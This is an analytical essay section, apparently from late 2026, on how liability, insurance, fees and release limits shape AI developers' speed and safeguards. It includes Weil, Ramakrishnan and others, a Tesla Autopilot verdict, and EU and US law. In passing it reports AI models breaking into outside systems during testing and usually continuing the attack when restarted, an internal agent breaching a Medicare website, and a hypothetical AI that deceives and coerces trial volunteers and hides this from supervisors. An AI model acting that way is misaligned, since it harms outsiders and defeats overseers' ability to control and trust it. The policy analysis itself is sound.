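The strongest evidence that developers take outsiders into account comes from December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

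If criminals or hostile governments had learned the methods, most of the victims would probably have been people outside the two companies. Yet both companies gave up the scientific credit they would have gained by publishing. They also promised to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had chosen to publish rather than withhold when the danger was smaller. In July, it published two attacks that its researchers had found using Claude. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). On 30 November, it announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.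 Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical.

However, the companies also had self-interested reasons not to publish a working attack. Both use the vulnerable cryptography themselves, and they moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Publishing the attack could also have led to severe penalties. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and that the two sides coordinated their announcements. The director of national intelligence reminded the companies that they had promised to act responsibly in an agreement with the White House.

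Outsiders suffered some harm despite the secrecy. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply during a week of rumours and partial warnings, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

Withholding a method is also different from delaying a product. Neither company said it would hold back the models that had found the weaknesses. If the new safeguards later allow those models to go on sale, the episode will resemble Astra's release, in which safeguards that protected outsiders made a more capable product possible.

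### Other reasons for the same behaviour

Competition could explain quick releases even if safeguards played no part. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to persuade investors that they were growing fast, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to slow the whole industry, which suggests it sees limits to what one company can do alone. But if competition were all that mattered, OpenAI would have had no reason to delay part of Astra's release or make the product more awkward to use.

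Fear for their reputations could explain those delays, since the companies also had to reassure governments that their models were safe. Government pressure probably mattered most in the cryptography case, where officials were involved in the decision. OpenAI planned to have government agencies test Astra, but it describes the delay as its own decision under its own framework.

The companies may also have believed that their models were safe enough. Anthropic's experience shows how such a belief can be wrong. In July, it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, and was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped on its own. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers restarted the newest model from various points in the incident, it usually continued the attack.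 Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this serious.

Better tests would correct the behaviour of a developer that overestimates its safeguards, but might have no effect on one that doesn't care about outsiders.

Internal launch plans would help separate these explanations. A company might set a release date before it knows how well a new safeguard works. If it then repeatedly moves the date earlier after good test results and later after bad ones, while rivals' plans and government demands stay the same, the safeguard is affecting release speed. Companies presumably have such plans, but the published ones give only the final dates and the companies' reasons for them.

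Which incidents are known also depends on how thoroughly each company searched its records. Anthropic's first search missed a batch of test runs, including the one with the fourth break-in, and the company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first two organizations it contacted had not detected the intrusions, and OpenAI found the Australian breaches only by going back through old runs. A developer that never searched its records could have harmed as many people and have no incidents to report.

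## What liability, insurance and direct rules would change

A government could make developers pay for the harm they do to outsiders, or it could restrict what they release. Either remedy might make outsiders safer now, but it could also change how much of the next safety improvement developers give up by moving faster. A remedy can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

### Five rules for one developer

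The developer with two risks shows how this can happen. For each unit of release speed, it expects to lose *r* = 1 itself and causes outsiders an expected harm of *h* = 10, but it counts only 5 percent of that harm. The table compares having no rule with four rules, each strict enough to cut outsiders' harm from 67 to 9.1, the amount a developer would cause if it counted all of the harm. The last column shows what a safeguard that halves *h* would be worth to the developer. The figures leave out anything outsiders gain from faster release.

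| Rule | Outsiders' harm | Harm after halving *r* | Harm after halving *h* | Offset to halving *h* | Value of halving *h* to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 100 | 40 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Developer pays for all harm | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 83% | 6.1 |
| Flat charge of 9.5 per unit of speed | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Limit on speed | 9.1 | 9.1 | 4.5 | None | 0.2 |
| Limit on outsiders' expected harm | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | Complete | 6.0 |

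All four rules remove most of the danger from safeguards that protect the developer. A safeguard that halves the developer's own risk adds 33 to outsiders' harm when there is no rule, but only 0.4 when the developer pays for all the harm.

The rules differ much more when a safeguard protects outsiders. Under a speed limit or a flat charge, outsiders keep nearly all of the benefit, but the developer has almost no reason to build the safeguard. Under full payment or a limit on harm, the safeguard is worth about 6 to the developer, mainly because the developer can then go faster, and that extra speed also offsets the benefit to outsiders.

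Even with the 83 percent offset, outsiders suffer far less harm when developers must pay than they would with no rule, so the offset is not a reason to drop that requirement. A government that wanted outsiders to keep more of the gain could limit speed and separately require or subsidize the safeguard.

### Paying for near misses

In American law, someone injured by accident usually has to prove that the defendant was negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, who teaches at Touro Law, would apply strict liability to dangerous AI systems, so that developers would pay for the harm their systems caused no matter how careful they had been.

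Strict liability alone would not make companies pay in full for disasters that cost more than any company has. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore proposes collecting the money earlier, when a system does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. Courts would add punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to account for the risk of that catastrophe.

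In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Split among the victims, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

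Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* also considers a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. The developer would owe a millionth of the value of that loss, or about $112 billion if only the roughly 8 billion people now alive are counted, at $14 million a life. Without such a rule, eliminating the risk would be worth only $1.75 million to the owners of a company worth $1.75 trillion. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that a lab facing this risk should wait six months for better safety tools and be as cautious as if it owned the world.

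The proposal stops working above a certain level of risk, though. At the same value per life, the bill reaches $1.75 trillion when the chance of extinction is about one in 64,000, and at any higher risk the developer is judgment-proof again.

Weil gives a formula for dividing the punitive damages among victims. Let *N* be the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, *C* the victim's own loss and *T* the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. The victim receives

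*N* × (*C*/*T*) × (*E*/*Ē*)

where *E* measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk, and *Ē* is the average of *E* across all the compensable injuries. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *E* is 1. If they barely affect that risk, *E* is close to zero and the victim gets little beyond compensation.

### If no warning comes

The $2 billion award in the clinical trial matches the risk only if a near miss was certain to happen. If the chance of one was one in ten, the developer could have expected to pay $200 million for taking a $2 billion risk. A jury that followed the formula would correct for this, because *T* would be a tenth as large and the award ten times as high. But if the chance was one in a thousand, the award would have to be $2 trillion, more than the company is worth. So the scheme is weakest against systems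 that would behave well until they caused a catastrophe.

A developer might also fix only the failures that lead to lawsuits. For example, it could train a model to stop telling lies that users catch, without removing its tendency to deceive people when more is at stake. Weil's formula is meant to prevent this, since halving the small harms leaves *N* unchanged and so doesn't reduce the total punitive damages. But as Weil acknowledges, a developer that eliminated the small harms entirely would pay nothing, whatever risk of catastrophe remained. The fix would then give the developer a reason to go faster, as a seat belt does for a driver.

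Weil accepts that either problem could defeat the proposal but sees no strong reason to expect either. The break-ins of 2026 somewhat support this view, because AI models revealed dangerous behaviour while doing fairly limited damage.

Trout raises practical objections. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. Juries' estimates of the catastrophic risk would vary widely, so developers would get only vague guidance about what to fix. A developer might decide it was safer to invest in lawyers than in safeguards.

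### What a developer may prefer not to know

Anthropic and OpenAI found most of their models' break-ins by searching their own records. If a developer could have to pay for a catastrophe that never happened each time it found a break-in, it would have less reason to search.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan considers the disincentive to test products one of liability's most serious faults. A company can cite its tests as proof of care, but testing also creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. In other risky industries, regulators often push companies to test anyway. Discouraging tests could be especially harmful in AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their own models might do.

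Strict liability would only partly solve this problem, because evidence of wrongdoing would still tend to increase jury awards. Weil's measure of the catastrophic risk includes what the developer should have known, so ignorance would not be a complete defence, but victims would still have to persuade a jury of what a proper investigation would have found.

Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to look for and disclose harm, or if they don't hire independent investigators. Executives who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan doubts that these changes would be enough, and wants government officials or independent experts to have the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

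Strict liability has another weakness when a developer can't pay. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1 percent chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the developer either way, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence law, it might keep its assets by convincing a jury that it had been careful, so it has a reason to choose the less destructive option.

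The same reasoning applies to the disaster that might kill 10 million people. A precaution that halved the death toll was worth nothing to the owners when they were certain to lose the company. If it also raised their chance of winning in court by 10 percentage points, it would be worth $1.75 billion to them.

Liability could make a company more reckless after an accident. A developer that expects a lawsuit to ruin it has little left to lose, so it may rush out a riskier product in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection".

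Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law can restrain speed at all. Courts tend to judge how carefully people do something and seldom how much they do it. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call that choice negligent. Weil argues that a developer could similarly escape liability for releasing a dangerous model if no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a jury could find the release itself careless, as courts have done with drugs too harmful for anyone to take.

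On Weil's view, a developer that has taken every standard precaution can release as fast as it likes without adding to its liability, while on Ramakrishnan's, negligence law can restrain speed too. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

### Lawsuits or regulators first

An earlier article, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), treated lawsuits mainly as a way to fill the gap until regulation arrived and to supplement it afterwards. Lawsuits can take years, and harms such as election interference don't fit neatly into claims for injury or property damage.

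Weil replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers don't bear the risks they create. A jury would find it hard to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, but a regulator deciding how strict to be has to make a similar estimate before anything has gone wrong. A legislature could also announce the liability rules in advance, so developers would not have to wait years for the first judgment.

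Weil's better argument is that developers who expect to pay for all harm have a reason to look for safeguards nobody has invented yet. A regulator can require established practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. In the table, the safeguard was worth more than three times as much to the developer under full payment as under no rule.

Even so, Weil sees a role for other measures, because liability can't cover all of the harm that comes from racing. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese labs catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous system to stay ahead, no court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm.

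Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan favoured building on tort law because dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 they were appearing, and Ramakrishnan now says rules that apply before release are urgent.

### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer causes a disaster it can't pay for, the others should pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, perhaps estimated from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue. American states protect customers of failed insurance companies with funds that work in a similar way.

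Victims would recover more money if developers guaranteed one another's liabilities. Five developers each worth $1.75 trillion could together cover a $5 trillion disaster, while one alone could cover about a third of it. The five could still pay only 6 percent of the $140 trillion loss in the example of 10 million deaths.

The developers would also have a reason to watch one another. They might share safety tools, pay for joint audits or refuse cheap cover to a company with weak safeguards. Friedman recognizes that a developer might take less care if its rivals would pay for its mistakes. The simplest protection against this is to make the company at fault pay everything it has before anyone else contributes, so that it has as much at stake as it does now.

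Shared liability has a less obvious drawback in a race. In Tan's model, racers ignore a catastrophe that would hurt them equally whoever caused it. If rivals had to pay for one another's disasters, more of the loss would fall on them equally in this way. A developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's would also have more reason to release first, because it would be partly liable for the rival's accident. Friedman's plan would slow such a race only if the companies' new interest in one another's safety led them to agree on restraint.

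The formula for dividing the bill also affects the incentive to improve safeguards. If a company's share of the bill for a rival's disaster depended on its computing power or revenue, a better filter wouldn't reduce that share. Such a formula would mostly discourage companies from being large.

### When insurance restores the missing cost

Compulsory insurance could make a developer pay for a disaster through premiums, while it still had the money, but it could also create moral hazard. Trout argues that the overall effect depends on how distorted the developer's incentives were to begin with and how well the insurer monitors the developer.

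Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would save society $50 million a year on average. The table shows the average yearly saving to the owners of a small developer and a large one, assuming courts would hold them liable and the insurance covers the whole loss.

| Insurance | Developer worth $200 million | Developer worth $1.75 trillion |
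|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $50 million |
| Premium that follows the risk | $50 million | $50 million |
| Same premium whatever the developer does | Nothing | Nothing |

A premium that rises with the risk makes the small developer bear the cost of harm it could not otherwise pay for. The large developer could already pay for this accident, so insurance can only leave its incentives unchanged or weaken them. A fixed premium is the worst choice for both once they are in business, though its cost might keep the small developer from starting.

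Besides setting the premium, insurers can keep customers careful by leaving them to pay part of each loss, inspecting their operations or refusing to cover them until they improve. But Trout describes critics' examples of insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement to insure everyday AI errors, which customers and existing liability already discourage fairly well. A better requirement would cover only catastrophes, with a single specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers. It would also bar a developer from insuring itself through a company it alone owned.

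Weil would require developers to have more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough money to cover itself could not release the model. An insurer might be more cautious than an overconfident developer. However, Weil told AXRP that existing policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, so a requirement far above that might act as a ban, at least until insurers offered more.

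### Fees and taxes

Trout proposes that the government promise to cover developers' liability for disasters too large for any insurer, in exchange for a compulsory fee on each large training run. Because the fee is charged per run, the government would collect it whether or not a near miss ever occurred. If the fee equalled the expected loss, a run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people would incur a fee of $140 million. At a 1 percent chance, the fee would be $1.4 trillion, which would stop almost any developer from going ahead.

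The government would need an estimate of the risk. Trout suggests surveying experts, including the developers, and paying more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty if people expect most others to be honest. A developer would still want to understate the risk to reduce its own fee, so the government could ignore that developer's answers when calculating its fee.

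The design of the fee determines how developers respond to safeguards. The American nuclear programme set each plant's fee according to its maximum power output, so operators could not lower the fee by making a plant safer. An AI fee based only on computing power would have the same fault. A fee based on each developer's own risk would reward safeguards, but would also make larger training runs cheaper as safety improved. Trout wants to spend the fees on safety research, which could reduce what every developer pays for risk. Developers would probably use some of the savings to move faster, but they would still pay for the remaining risk.

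An ordinary tax would be simpler to collect. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that taxes could discourage harmful activity, compensate people who lose from AI and pay for oversight. Tax authorities already know how to audit companies, and the US Congress can pass many tax measures by a simple majority. But officials can tax only what they can measure, and companies may move the taxed activity to another country.

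A tax on electricity would encourage AI developers to use less power, which is useful if the harm is higher bills for people who live near data centres. It would have little effect on the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, except by making all development more expensive. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Such a tax would share out the gains from AI, but the amount would not depend on how safely a company released its next model.

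Weil prefers liability to taxes because it is hard to measure how much one decision by a lab adds to the risk, whereas each tonne of carbon dioxide does a similar amount of damage. This is a good argument about catastrophes, but diffuse harms are closer to the carbon case because many victims will never sue. A charge based on the amount of fraud that investigators traced to each model could account for losses that never reach court, although developers of easily traced models would pay more than their share.

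### Limits on release and safety requirements

A direct limit prevents any offset as long as the developer would otherwise go faster. If a regulator bans a model until 1 March, a better filter in January does not bring the release forward, so outsiders get all of the filter's benefit. Once the developer no longer wants to exceed the limit, it responds to safeguards as it would without one. The regulator may also relax the limit because safety has improved, in which case the government makes the trade-off instead of the company.

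Unlike a fixed date, a rule that allows release once a model passes a safety test resembles the limit on harm in the table, so the offset could be complete. Such a rule still protects outsiders well if the permitted risk is low and the test measures it accurately.

A limit that covered only a model's public release date could shift risk to internal use or greater autonomy, because the company would still be free to pursue both. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare website, for example, came from an internal agent.

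Many laws instead require a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a minimum can make a product less safe. In its model, a general-purpose developer first chooses how much to invest in a system's performance and safety. A specialist, such as a healthcare company, then invests further in both before selling the product, and the two share the revenue.

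Suppose, using invented numbers, that without regulation the developer brings safety up to 6 and the specialist raises it to 10. A new law requires the specialist's product to reach 9. The developer can now stop at 3, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference to sell anything. The specialist does only what the law requires, so the final product reaches 9 instead of 10.

Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. It occurs only when the required level is no higher than the market would have reached anyway, and never when the rule applies to the general-purpose developer alone. They prove it can happen in a wide class of cases where costs rise with the square of investment. Stronger requirements on both companies can improve safety and leave both better off, because each can invest without worrying that the other will take advantage of it.

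The model represents safety as a single number, so it can't show who would suffer from the decline. It applies most clearly to risks that a specialist can fix, such as bad medical advice. A healthcare company can do little about a general-purpose AI model that helps a stranger make a toxin, so a rule aimed at that danger has to apply to the developer.

### A bystander in Florida

A court has already ordered Tesla to pay for harm to bystanders from software that partly controlled a car. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone as he approached an intersection and failed to brake. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and left Dillon Angulo with lifelong injuries. If Autopilot made McGee more willing to take his attention off the road, the crash would be an example of risk compensation that harmed third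 parties.

A Miami jury awarded $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025). Tesla was responsible for $42.6 million of the compensation, about a third, and all of the punitive damages. In total, it was liable for $243 million, almost twice the victims' compensation. A very high award in one case can make up for cases where victims never sue.

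The trial judge upheld the verdict, but Tesla appealed. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award had no legal basis because the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That cut would reduce Tesla's bill to about $170 million.

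The case shows how far Weil's proposal is from current practice. Tesla's punitive damages are 4.7 times its share of the compensation, and three states consider that excessive. Under Weil's proposal, punitive damages in the clinical trial example would be 200 times the compensation. The verdict also came more than six years after the crash, and an AI developer could replace its model many times in that period.

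### The law in December 2026

The European Union is extending strict liability to software, including AI systems, through its revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that go on the market after that date. An injured person, who may be a bystander, has to show that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes one too difficult to prove.

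The directive covers death, injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data. It does not let businesses or government agencies claim for their own losses, so it would not have helped the Australian agencies that OpenAI's models entered. Ramakrishnan identifies a related gap in American product liability law, which can't be applied when a model escapes from a developer's internal tests, although negligence law can.

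Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or about a thousandth of 1 percent of the loss in the example of 10 million deaths.

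Such a fine could still matter, because the Commission can impose it without waiting for a disaster. In that example, waiting several months would have saved the owners $8.75 billion in expected losses but cost them $10 billion in profit, so they gained $1.25 billion by releasing early. A certain fine of $1.5 billion for early release would make waiting the better choice, but releasing early would still be better if the chance of the fine was below about 83 percent. The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the European market could have a much larger effect.

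American law is less settled. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic misuse of their models. Disclosure rules can counter developers' tendency to stay silent for fear of lawsuits, but they don't make developers pay for the harm their models cause.

U.S. senators introduced bills in 2025 that would have opposite effects on AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under a federal product liability law. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their systems if the developers published certain information about how the systems work. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver assistance systems failed in committee in March 2026, as the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) reported, though its sponsor could reintroduce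 it.

Other campaigners have asked a court to block further work on the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in November 2026 under California's laws against unfair business practices, citing company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. If the court issued the order, the five companies could not respond to better safeguards by developing those models faster while it lasted. The public would also lose any benefits those models would have brought, and developers outside the lawsuit could continue their work.
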